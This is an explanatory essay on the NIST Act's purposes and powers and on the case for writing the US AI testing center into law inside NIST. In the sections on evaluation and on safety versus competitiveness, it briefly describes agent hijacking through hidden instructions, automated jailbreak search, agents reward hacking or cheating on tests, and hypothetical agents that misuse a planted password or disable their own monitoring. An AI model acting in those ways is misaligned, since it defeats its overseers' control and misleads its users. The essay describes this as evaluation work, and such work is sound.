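# NIST's founding law and the US government's AI safety body

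## NIST and the AI body inside it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement laboratory and part of the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Since 2023 it has also housed the federal body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses that an attacker could use. That body has agreements with leading AI companies and offices in Washington and San Francisco. No law establishes it, but several members of Congress have proposed one. Such a law might protect work on AI safety, or it might permanently tie the body to the commercial success of American firms. Which outcome is more likely depends a good deal on NIST itself.

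### What NIST produces

NIST calibrates instruments, keeps official time, accredits testing laboratories and runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of software flaws. It also sells reference materials, which are samples that NIST has measured carefully enough for other laboratories to check their equipment against. One is a cigarette tobacco filler, made to help manufacturers and importers meet a federal duty to report harmful constituents. The Food and Drug Administration, not NIST, imposes that duty and can act against firms that ignore it.

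The other kind of standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as managing passwords. NIST's guidelines on digital identity advise organizations to stop making people change passwords on a fixed schedule, because people respond by choosing weak and predictable ones. Federal agencies have to follow the guidelines, and many banks and hospitals have adopted them voluntarily. Private bodies write most formal standards in the United States, and NIST's researchers contribute measurements and sit on the committees.

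NIST is therefore a non-regulatory agency, with no general power to bind private firms by rule, order, license or penalty. It does have programs that help firms, including the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises smaller manufacturers, and the program that distributes federal semiconductor money. NIST's recent news includes seven letters of intent from the Commerce Department for $874 million in incentives under the CHIPS and Science Act, about 87 times the AI body's annual funding.

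### The law behind an agency

A federal agency has the powers that Congress gives it. Its organic statute is the law that creates it and states its purposes, functions and powers. NIST's organic statute is the NIST Act, which Congress passed in 1901, rewrote in 1988 and has amended since. The Act is in chapter 7 of title 15 of the US Code.

A statute like this can contain purpose clauses, duties and powers. Imagine a law for a federal bridge office. Its purpose clause might state that the law exists to keep travelers safe and commerce moving, which by itself requires nobody to do anything in particular. The law might also require the office to inspect every bridge every two years, which is a duty, and allow it to close a bridge that fails, which is a power. Without that power, the office could only write reports about bad bridges. Lawyers and political scientists disagree about how much a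 purpose clause matters to the people who run an agency.

An office can also exist without an organic statute. A cabinet secretary has some freedom to organize a department and can create a new unit under the department's existing legal authority. The next secretary can then rename, redirect or close that unit. Codifying the unit means giving it a basis in statute, after which only another law can abolish it outright.

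An authorization permits a program and suggests a sum, while an appropriation provides the money, and the two amounts can differ widely. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a bill to codify the AI body would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million. Even if the bill became law, the body would get no additional money until an appropriations act provided it. A body can also operate without codification, since Congress has already put money toward this one without enacting a law that sets out its purposes and duties.

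### Three names and no statute

The Biden administration created the body by executive action in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) announced that it would continue to operate within NIST. In the fall of 2026 it became the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the title of its official NIST page. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the change more aspirational than accurate. As of December 5, 2026, the body still had no statute of its own.

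As far as public reporting shows, the body came closest to being codified in law in June 2026, when the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to do so. The bill would give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, again abbreviated as CAISI. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to start over in the next one. Democrats then take over the majority, as Dille (2026) notes in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

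The center is small for its subject. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Formally, it is a research unit that reports directly to the director of NIST, but two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

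### What evaluating a frontier model involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though each bill draws the line in a different place. Nobody, including the company that trained it, can tell what a model can do by reading its code, so testers have to try it. They need access to do that, preferably before the public has it, but the center cannot demand access and relies on voluntary agreements with AI developers. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) said the agreements provide access before and after release, a confidential exchange of results, and a waiver of the company's terms of service. Testers need the waiver because they have to jailbreak the model, which means getting past its safeguards with requests that the terms would normally forbid.

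The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a program can score. A cybersecurity benchmark might give the model software with a known flaw and record whether it writes code that exploits the flaw. Scores are easier to produce than to interpret. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from early 2026, the center acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. It has also published research on how AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, cheat on tests to raise their scores. A score can also be misleadingly low if the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time.

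Other tests put the model under attack. The center's staff studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and an agent that reads the text carries them out as though they came from its user. For this work, they built an imitation of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. The center also built an automated attacker that runs an evolutionary search. It tries many attacks, keeps the more successful ones, varies them and tries again. This gives an estimate of how much effort it takes to break each model. The center found that fixed security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model holds up against an attacker who adapts.

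A third kind of study compares people who have the model with people who do not, and the difference is called the model's "uplift". The center was still working out how to measure uplift on November 24, 2026, when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft guide for public comment.

A measurement laboratory lacks the knowledge needed to answer questions about weapons, so the center chairs a task force with the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Outside groups such as the research organizations RAND and METR have research or data agreements with the center. Such agreements can give it private benchmarks.

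The center's work produces evidence, but the center doesn't pass, fail or license AI systems. The Associated Press compares the work to car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and then sets mandatory national standards. The AI center also runs tests, but it has no power to impose requirements.

### Safety, security and competitiveness

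"Safety" has many meanings in discussions of AI, and the argument over the center makes little sense without distinguishing them.

A safety mission means measuring and reducing harm from AI systems, whether or not this helps industry. This includes unintended harm, such as the loss of human control over a system. A typical test checks whether a model evades its developer's controls. Testers might give an agent a job it can't finish with its permissions, leave a password where it can find it, and watch whether it uses the password or switches off the software that logs its actions.

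Security is narrower and assumes an adversary, such as a terrorist, a criminal hacker or a foreign state. The typical security task is to test whether a model helps someone build a weapon. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, the center's chemistry and biology team creates benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities and evaluates how those capabilities affect national security.

A body has a competitiveness orientation if it tends to choose and judge its work by how much the work helps American firms lead. The obvious task for such a body is to compare American and Chinese models. The center has assessed several models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, and NIST's March 2026 slides list tracking the competition between the United States and China as one of its five focus areas. Such a comparison can be sound measurement, and it counts as a competitiveness task because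 of its intended use.

Safety and security overlap heavily. An attack with a poison, for example, concerns both. But a safety mission narrowed to security leaves out cases without an adversary, where the model itself does something its makers did not want. On the center's official page, NIST promises a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not among the examples, though "such as" leaves room for it. The center's agent security team does list "reward hacking" among its subjects, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. This behavior is close to the core of the safety problem.

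Safety and competitiveness need not conflict. Customers buy more of a product they trust, and a NIST report on how to judge AI standards lists innovation, competition, harm reduction and public trust together as goals.

A single test can also serve both security and commercial aims. An agent that follows a stranger's hidden instructions is a security problem for whoever deploys it, in any country. NIST's slides also present the automated attacker as a way to show how much more vulnerable Chinese models are, which is a selling point for American ones. Uplift studies, which compare people with and without a model, can serve either aim. They could reveal whether a model helps a novice grow a dangerous virus, while the center's applied systems team describes uplift studies that measure gains in productivity.

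A list of the center's tests therefore does not show which mission it serves. The two missions lead to different decisions when a result is unwelcome. Suppose the center discovers, a week before release, that an American company's best model disables its own monitoring whenever it can. Officials with a safety mission would press the company to fix the model and would want to warn anyone exposed to it. Officials with a competitiveness mission would weigh the finding against the delay and the ground that a Chinese rival might gain. The mission also matters for routine decisions. Ten million dollars does not pay for every test, so someone has to decide which models to test first, which risks can wait and who can read the results.

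Law is one of the things that might govern those choices, either through the NIST Act or through a new law for the center itself. The NIST Act directs NIST to strengthen American industry and gives it almost no power over private firms. That may shape everything the center attempts, or it may have little effect on the center's daily work. A new law could give the center duties, a claim on money and some protection from a secretary who wanted to close it. It could also entrench whatever purposes its drafters wrote down, making them hard for later officials or majorities to change, while the NIST Act stayed in force.

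## What NIST's founding law says and which powers it withholds

The NIST Act opens with seven congressional findings and four purposes (15 U.S.C. § 271), most of which concern manufacturing. The duties and powers come later in the Act, and very few of them apply to private firms.

### Seven findings and four purposes

Congress's first finding in NIST's founding law is that the country's future prosperity depends on "a strong manufacturing base" and on continual improvement in production and quality control. The second is that precise measurements, calibrations and standards help American companies compete in world markets. The third is that scientific research leads to better measurement methods and to new processes that industry can turn into products.

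In the fourth finding, Congress found that scientific progress, public safety and product compatibility also depend on precise measurement. This is the only finding that mentions safety and the only one that doesn't mention industry or manufacturing. In the fifth, Congress credited the old National Bureau of Standards with developing basic measurements and leading cooperative work among private companies. The sixth finding is that the government should maintain a national laboratory that provides measurement methods and helps American companies use new technology. The seventh is that the laboratory should also serve trade associations, state technology programs, labor organizations, professional societies and schools by spreading information about technologies such as automated manufacturing.

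The other mention of safety is in the first purpose, which is by far the longest. Congress meant to rename and restructure the bureau to better "enhance the competitiveness of American industry", while keeping its traditional function as the lead national laboratory for measurement, calibration and quality assurance. Public safety comes last in the list of things those techniques support, after commerce, technological progress, and better products and manufacturing. The other three purposes are about industry alone. They are to help private firms profit from advanced technology, to advance joint research that firms can put to commercial use, and to promote the sharing of risks and skills that American manufacturers need.

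Congress rewrote the law to increase competitiveness, and section 271 describes public safety as one of several things that good measurement already supported. The section mentions "public safety" twice and "competitiveness" only once, but the way it uses the terms is better evidence of their roles than the count. Congress did not ask NIST to decide how safe a product should be. It also did not say what NIST should do when safety and commercial success conflict, perhaps because measurement work such as calibrating a pressure gauge rarely raises such a conflict.

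Officials can therefore cite section 271 to justify either testing AI models for dangerous behavior or concentrating the laboratory's work on helping American companies sell, though they have much more text to cite for the second purpose.

### What Congress feared in 1988

The law had no such statement for most of the agency's history. Before 1988, section 271 was a single sentence that renamed the Office of Standard Weights and Measures the National Bureau of Standards. The section on functions let the Secretary of Commerce undertake listed activities as the need arose in government agencies, scientific institutions and industrial enterprises.

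*Public Law 100-418* (1988) replaced both sections. It was a large trade law, and the part about NIST has its own short title, the Technology Competitiveness Act. The neighboring parts show what worried Congress. A provision just before the NIST part lets the President block foreign takeovers of American companies on national security grounds. A few pages after the NIST part, Congress created a Competitiveness Policy Council, citing "the decline of United States industry" and a serious erosion of the institutions and policies that had supported American competitiveness. Congress also complained that the government lacked good information about foreign competitors' strategies and had no coherent policy on trade, research, education or regulation, and it warned that economic decline endangered the industrial base on which the military relied.

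Congress feared that foreign manufacturers were overtaking American ones, and it turned to its measurement laboratory as part of the answer. It was still worried in 1992, when it declared in a policy statement that NIST's programs had to be stronger for the nation to stay economically competitive. That statement is now a note to the U.S. Code's *Findings* on technology and innovation. The same law set up a commission to compare the cost of capital for American companies with that in countries such as Germany and Japan.

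The 1988 law also contains a small protection for safety work. Congress gave the Director of NIST 120 days to submit a plan for reorganizing the agency to serve competitiveness, but required that the plan "make no changes" in two units that did safety work, the Center for Building Technology and the Center for Fire Research. The protection was weak, because the next paragraph allowed the Director to revise the plan after giving congressional committees 60 days' notice.

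Congress has amended the NIST Act many times since then, but it has left section 271 as it was in 1988.

### The functions, and a later role as presidential adviser

Section 272 establishes NIST within the Department of Commerce and sets out what it may do. As it appears in the U.S. Code, subsection (b) lists thirteen functions. Several are services to industry, such as helping companies improve quality, modernize their manufacturing and bring new products to market faster. Others are typical work for a measurement laboratory, namely keeping the national standards of measurement, making them compatible with those of other countries, and determining physical constants. In a third group, NIST coordinates the work of government bodies and private organizations on agreed standards. None of the thirteen functions contains the word "safety".

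AI testing still fits under the list. NIST may develop methods for testing "systems, including those used by the Federal Government", and may advise government and industry on scientific and technical problems. It may also sign contracts, research agreements and, since 2022, the more flexible arrangements that federal law calls "other transactions". Subsection (c) lets NIST carry out 32 more activities, including research on protecting people from radiation, the fire resistance of building materials and the security of election systems. The last item allows anything similar that the Director considers appropriate. NIST calls these two subsections its programmatic authorities.

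The opening words of subsection (b) matter more than any single item. They authorize the Secretary, acting through the Director, to take all actions "necessary and appropriate to accomplish the purposes of this chapter", so the purposes in section 271 help define the authority in section 272. An opponent of a NIST program could argue that it is unlawful because it serves none of the four purposes. That argument would probably fail against AI safety testing, because the first purpose covers measurement that supports public safety. The same words would provide an even stronger legal basis for a program that measured how far ahead American models were.

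Those opening words also allow the Secretary, again acting through the Director, to serve as the President's principal adviser on standards policy relating to the nation's "technological competitiveness and innovation ability". Congress added this role to the 1988 text through the American Innovation and Competitiveness Act. An earlier edition of the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* lacks it, and the notes to the current edition date it to January 6, 2017, when the Act became law. The provision describes NIST's role in standards policy in terms of competitiveness and does not mention safety.

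The 2017 act also based a new duty on one of the old purposes. It required the Director to write a strategic plan for NIST's laboratories that would expand the commercial and industrial uses of their work. "In accordance with" the third purpose in section 271, the plan had to include measures of how well research results were reaching industry and to document "any positive benefits" for the recipients' competitiveness. The provision does not require the plan to document benefits for public safety.

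### What "non-regulatory" means in law

NIST describes itself as "a non-regulatory agency", but the term does not appear in section 271 or 272. Congress had not given NIST the power to regulate, so it did not need to forbid NIST from regulating.

Suppose an AI company refuses to let NIST test a new model. NIST cannot force the company to hand over the model or answer questions, and it cannot search the company's offices. It cannot delay the model's release or require a passing score first. If the company agrees to the tests and the results are alarming, NIST has no authority to set a binding limit, withdraw the model from sale or fine the company. It can publish its findings, subject to any promise of confidentiality, and it can alert an agency that has such powers.

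In the rest of the Act, by contrast, companies are NIST's customers. Section 273 allows NIST to exercise its functions for governments, scientific societies, schools, companies and individuals, and refers to their "requests for the services of the Institute".

Congress has written a few narrow, express limits too. When it asked NIST in 2014 to support voluntary standards for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack, it barred NIST from requiring particular solutions, products or product designs. It also barred federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using information that companies shared for that work to regulate them, which makes it safer for companies to be candid with NIST. This second bar covers only the cybersecurity work. Section 278h-1, the AI section of the Act, has no equivalent for AI test results.

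### The exceptions

Section 277 gives the Secretary of Commerce only a weak argument for authority over AI companies. The section, *Regulations* (2024) in the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary to make regulations about fees, the accuracy of standards that customers submit for verification, the sealing of standards, the handling of money, and "such other matters" as the Secretary considers necessary for carrying the chapter into effect. That last phrase is broad, but a regulation under section 277 can only carry out what is already in the chapter, and neither section 272 nor section 278h-1 imposes a duty on AI companies. Courts also tend to interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and the items here all concern NIST's own services.

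Computer security is an exception, but only for the government's systems. The U.S. Code's *Computer standards program* (section 278g-3) requires NIST to develop standards and minimum security requirements for federal agencies' information systems. NIST consults other agencies, gives the public a chance to comment and submits the result to the Secretary of Commerce, with a recommendation on how far it should be compulsory. Under title 40's *Responsibilities for Federal information systems standards*, the Secretary then has six months to decide. Minimum security requirements must be "compulsory and binding", and the Secretary judges how far other standards need to be. The President may reject or change any of them, but cannot delegate that decision and must give public notice of it. The scheme excludes national security systems.

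Even here, NIST drafts the standards but another official makes them mandatory. That official was the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, until August 2022, when Congress transferred the job to the Secretary. The standards also apply to some private firms, because the law covers systems that a contractor operates for an agency. An AI company that runs such a system may have to follow requirements that NIST's staff wrote, but only for that system.

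The strongest exception is the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST send a team to find out why a building failed. The U.S. Code's *Composition of Teams* requires at least one NIST employee on each team, and the sections that follow allow team members to enter the property, inspect design and maintenance records during reasonable hours, test components and take evidence away. The Director may issue subpoenas for witnesses and documents. If someone disobeys, the Attorney General can go to a federal court, which may punish the refusal as contempt.

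Congress modeled these powers on those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. A team can force an owner to explain why a structure failed, but the law gives NIST no authority to make anyone adopt a building code, standard or practice, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Surfside Building Collapse*.

Under this exception, NIST can compel evidence about building failures even though it cannot set rules. Congress could give the AI center a comparable right to obtain models and test records without making NIST any more of a regulator than it is now. Doing so would require a new law, because the existing powers apply only to building failures.

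Other authorities can also give force to what NIST writes. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Fryc describes how state legislatures increasingly point AI developers and users toward voluntary frameworks, including NIST's framework for managing AI risk. The framework can then have legal consequences in a state even though it has none in federal law. In May 2026, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), which suggests that no statute yet requires even federal agencies to use the framework.

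### Specific mandates beside the general purpose

Much of chapter 7 goes beyond the work described in section 271. Section 278f covers a Fire Research Center. Section 281a, *Structural failures*, which Congress enacted in 1985, allows NIST to investigate on its own initiative why a structure that the public uses has failed, after consulting the local authorities. No part of its report is admissible in a lawsuit for damages, which presumably makes it easier for engineers to be frank. In 2023 Congress added a section on detecting xylazine, a veterinary sedative found in street drugs.

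None of this work has much to do with the competitiveness of American industry. Congress evidently thought it could give NIST safety work without amending the 1988 purposes, and it added each new mandate alongside them. Such a mandate authorizes NIST to do the work, and sometimes requires it to, but does not determine how much money or attention the work gets. Fire and building research at NIST have had a mixed history on both counts.

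NIST's founding law has had a section on AI since January 1, 2021, when that year's defense authorization act became law. The section, numbered 278h-1 in the U.S. Code, predates the AI center by almost three years. It opens with a four-part mission. NIST "shall" advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI, and it shall support the development of a risk-mitigation framework for deploying AI systems, technical standards and guidelines that promote trustworthy AI, and standards for detecting bias in training data and applications.

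Congress also gave the Director two years to work with public and private organizations on a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI, and told the Director to update it periodically. The framework must provide methods for developing trustworthy systems, assessing their trustworthiness and mitigating their risks. It must also establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, which include safety, security, robustness, transparency, privacy, fairness and explainability. It may not require anyone to use a particular product. When NIST released the resulting AI Risk Management Framework, Federal News Network reported that it was non-binding and not specific to any industry.

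Most of the language closest to the center's present work is in the optional parts of the section. The Director "may" support measurement research and best practices on the "safety and robustness" of AI systems, under which Congress listed verification, security, control and resistance to adversarial attacks. The Director may also support benchmarks for "safety assurance" and, since 2022, set up testbeds, which are controlled environments for examining what makes an AI system fail, malfunction or give way to an attack. Another 2022 provision, outside the NIST Act but also in the U.S. Code, adds to NIST's work technical standards that promote "safe and trustworthy" AI.

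The AI center's safety work already has a fairly good legal basis in section 278h-1, which does not contain the word "competitiveness." But a Director could probably end all research on whether models resist human control without breaking any duty in the section, as long as NIST kept supporting standards and updating its framework. The section does not mention the center, or require NIST to test a particular model, test before release or warn anyone about a result. Congress authorized $64 million for the whole section in fiscal 2021, rising to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, the last year listed. The center's $10 million for fiscal 2026 is about a ninth of that final figure.

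### How NIST's law affects a body inside NIST

For now, the AI center gets its legal authority from NIST's statute, so it can do only what the Secretary and the Director can do. A law codifying the center could give it more powers. If that law gave it only a name and a list of tasks, the center would still have to ask companies for access to their models.

Whether NIST's **stated purposes** would apply to a codified center depends partly on how Congress drafts the law. Section 271 lists four purposes of "this chapter", which was "this Act" in the law as Congress passed it. A new section of the NIST Act would therefore come under these 1988 purposes by default, while a freestanding law could set its own. Congress could also put the center in the NIST Act but tie it to other purposes, as it did in section 278h-1 when it let the Director sign contracts for AI work. Those contracts are tied to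 the purposes of "this division", which the editors of the Code think probably means the part of the 2021 defense act that deals with AI. Contracts under NIST's general power, by contrast, must further the purposes of the chapter.

The Secretary of Commerce directs NIST through its Director. The Secretary could once also act through other officials "if appropriate", but Congress deleted those words in 2007. The 1988 law gave the Director general supervision of NIST and of "the exercise of its functions", and required the Senate to approve the President's choice of Director. Together, the Secretary and the Director can decide which models the center tests first and how prominently it reports the results, unless Congress makes those decisions itself. The provisions on NIST's functions include no reporting line to a White House office like the informal one that former officials described to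 the Associated Press.

Section 278 also establishes an advisory committee for NIST, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. The committee cannot give orders, but the Director had to consult it before submitting the 1988 reorganization plan.

Section 278i requires the Director to keep two **congressional committees** "fully and currently informed" about everything NIST does, including the work of any body inside it. They are the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The intelligence, armed services and homeland security committees can ask the center questions, but section 278i doesn't require the Director to keep them informed. This is slightly odd for a center that tests whether models help people build weapons, and it results entirely from placing the center in NIST.

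The last channel is **staffing**. Section 275 of the chapter covers hiring critical technical experts, and section 272 allows NIST to accept research associates, cash donations and donated equipment from industry. This could be useful for a small center in an expensive field, since an AI company might lend it an engineer or give it computing hardware. It could also be awkward, because the same company might have a model due for testing. Federal conflict-of-interest law would still apply, but the provision itself requires only that such gifts further the chapter's four purposes, which Congress wrote in 1988.

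## The case for writing the body into law inside NIST

If Congress added the AI center to the NIST Act, the center would come under the 1988 purposes by default. Many supporters of a law for the center still want it in NIST. They include AI companies and groups that want tighter control of those companies, and they disagree about what should follow codification.

### The supporters and their interests

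Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, ran the first large campaign. In July 2024 they sent congressional committees a letter signed by Amazon and dozens of others. A second letter followed in October, with more than 60 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already agreed to let the institute test their models. ITI and ARI (2024) wrote that a law would give "much needed certainty" to NIST's role in AI safety.

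Companies also stood to gain influence. The July signatories argued that a statute would let businesses of all sizes "continue to have a voice" in the standards, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which also signed. The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), another trade group, belongs to the consortium through which outside organizations help NIST develop AI guidelines. Its policy chief, Paul Lekas, mentioned the membership with pride in the endorsements published by the Office of Sen. Todd Young as *Future of AI Innovation* (2026). The Federation also belongs to the consortium, though its stated aim is to bring scientific expertise into policymaking. The Brookings Institution, a think tank with many funders, has a less obvious stake. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues for a permanent agency with well-paid,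 nonpartisan technical staff.

Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. Both presented it as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. The new text reflects the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Young's office. Cantwell's announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, still has "AI Safety Institute" in a heading, probably left over from an earlier version.

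In 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a House bill to codify the institute. Baksh (2025), in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*, reported his promise to try again. Obernolte later sponsored H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved in June 2026. Cantwell and Obernolte both serve on committees that oversee NIST, so their committees would keep oversight of the center if it stays there.

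### A law would be harder to undo

One official can close or redirect the center as long as it rests on executive action. If Congress wrote the center into law, opponents would need majorities in both chambers to abolish it, and their votes would be on record.

In an October 2024 TechCrunch story reposted by the blog mesazona (2024), Chris MacKenzie, ARI's communications director, predicted that a president who repealed Biden's executive order on AI would dismantle the institute. Donald Trump had promised to repeal the order. He revoked it in January 2025, but the institute survived under a new name. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The center's history so far is better evidence that officials can redirect it than that they will abolish it.

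Obernolte argues for codification on grounds of continuity. At a House hearing in January 2026, MeriTalk reported, he called it "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency and said the work needed a long-term mission. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that codification was important but also wanted the center to concentrate on standards, as "what NIST is really good at". His support makes the bill easier to pass, but it complicates the case for codification. A statute is supposed to restrain officials like Kratsios, and they may welcome one because they expect it to preserve the center as they have remade it.

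Permanence could also help with hiring. In July 2026 Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the experts the center needs could easily earn more in the private sector, as reported in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that a stable legal footing might attract more of them. People who take a pay cut to join the government would reasonably want their jobs to last beyond the next election.

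But the argument holds only if the law is specific enough that officials would break it by diverting the center from its work. According to Transformer, in 2026 the White House made major decisions about new models with little input from the center, and the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. A law that only established the center and listed its functions would probably have allowed both. If administrations have redirected offices that have their own statutes as easily as those that don't, codification would keep the center in existence but do little to protect its work.

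### Companies confide in an agency that cannot punish them

One argument for putting the center inside NIST is that it learns more because NIST has so little power. Before a release, testers need the unfinished model and a frank account of the weaknesses that the company's own staff have found. If the testers could also fine the company or block the release, the company would have reason to send its lawyers first, answer only the questions asked, and hold back anything that could become evidence against it. An engineer can admit to a problem and ask for help when the testers have neither power.

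The Federation of American Scientists backed the institute in 2024, citing NIST's lack of regulatory authority and long record of working with private firms. House Republicans made a similar connection in June 2026. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* credits H.R. 9363 with both strengthening voluntary collaboration with industry and barring the center from making or enforcing rules.

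The early record gives this some support. In November 2024, according to Brookings, the institute's researchers published a test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which they got around the model's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks. Anthropic kept sharing its models despite the unflattering result. Many other leading developers agreed to share theirs in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

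But by then the companies had other reasons to cooperate. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both obtained the government's approval before widely releasing their latest models, at a time of export-control threats and licensing requirements. NIST cannot impose export controls, but the Commerce Department can, and the center answers to the Secretary of Commerce. A company that tells the center about a dangerous capability may in effect be telling officials who can restrict its sales. The argument therefore depends on companies seeing the center as separate from the rest of the department, although the NIST Act does not stop regulators from using its AI test results.

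But a company can withdraw access it gives voluntarily. It would be most tempted to do so when its model was alarming or a rival was about to release a better one, which is when the public would most need the test.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, offer the fullest answer, although they defend voluntary testing in general and do not ask for a new law. Dean Ball is a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Kevin Frazier directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas. They propose that companies give the center two or three weeks with a model before general release. A company that skipped the test would take the blame for any cyberattack that followed, and voluntary testing is also the companies' best chance of avoiding a mandatory regime. Ball and Frazier doubt that existing law lets the president compel tests, so without voluntary access,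 the government may in practice have no access until Congress acts. Their condition is that the agencies receiving the information guard it well, because otherwise companies will conclude that cooperation leads to leaks.

Part of this answer works only while companies believe a mandate might come. If Congress wrote the center into law and convincingly ruled out anything stronger, companies would still fear bad publicity, but they would have less to gain by cooperating.

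Supporters also usually conclude too much from this argument. It gives a reason to deny the center the power to penalize companies, but a right to see their models is a separate power. Congress could give AI testers the subpoena power that NIST's building investigators have, though a company under subpoena might volunteer less. If a leading company shut the center out before releasing a dangerous model and faced no consequences, that would be strong evidence against relying on goodwill. Evidence that companies are just as candid with regulators would also weaken the argument.

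### NIST knows how to measure and has a name for neutrality

Buyers have reason to distrust a vendor's own tests. A laboratory that neither sells a competing product nor regulates the vendors can run the same test on every vendor's product, and buyers can then compare the results. Brookings cites facial recognition as an example. Since 2017, NIST has evaluated algorithms that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. On this view, a center in NIST would do the same for frontier models.

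Lekas of SIIA called NIST "uniquely positioned" to develop AI benchmarks and described its international influence as unmatched. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy fellow's memo for the Federation of American Scientists, cites NIST's encryption standards as a model and says the existing center's rigorous evaluations have already earned it credibility with industry and government. Brookings argues that only a government agency can bring all the relevant companies and researchers together. The consortium the Commerce Department announced in February 2024 had more than 280 member organizations.

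Facial recognition is easier to test, however, because examiners can know whether two photographs show the same person and check the algorithm's answer. They have no known answers to check against when testing whether a model would help a novice make a weapon or resist being switched off. NIST's experience with running repeatable tests and estimating error honestly should still help, but the argument depends on that skill carrying over to a subject where the methods are new.

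It also assumes that the skill belongs to NIST and not just to the people the center has hired. Transformer credits the center with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Such people could work in another agency. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, not a measurement laboratory, and Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic documents credited it with finding several vulnerabilities in recent models but listed none found by the American center. The British institute is far better funded and has more than three times the staff, so the comparison is weak evidence about NIST as a host, but it does show that a good testing body doesn't have to be in a measurement laboratory. If a body with similar funding did equally good work in another American department, NIST's expertise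 would be convenient but no longer a reason to keep the center there.

Neutrality is easier to lose. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, endorsed the Senate bill partly because the center could be "a beacon for exporting U.S. standards around the world". A buyer in Brazil or India who read that might trust the center's comparisons of American and Chinese models a little less. If foreign buyers came to see those comparisons as advertising, NIST's reputation would not have protected the center.

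### Trusted tests can serve safety and sales together

The fourth argument most directly addresses the worry about the 1988 purposes. The July 2024 signatories argued that many businesses have put off using AI partly because they cannot judge the risks. The Federation added that firms outside the technology sector often lack the means to build their own tests. Credible public tests would let those firms choose a reliable model. Developers would then have a commercial reason to make reliable models, which would increase both safety and adoption. Brookings warns that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares customers away.

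The risk of a catastrophe gives the industry another reason to care about safety. The Federation's memo compares a serious AI accident to Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania that hurt the whole nuclear industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that American leadership means nothing if people can't trust the models. On this view, NIST's purpose of promoting competitiveness gives officials a reason to fund safety tests.

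This holds best when the customer bears the harm. A hospital will pay for a model that does not leak its patients' records. It has much less commercial reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger design a pathogen, since the victims would be other people. A developer's losses from a catastrophe might also be far smaller than the public's. Buyers reward safety only as far as they can see it and want it, so the argument works only if that leads to enough safety.

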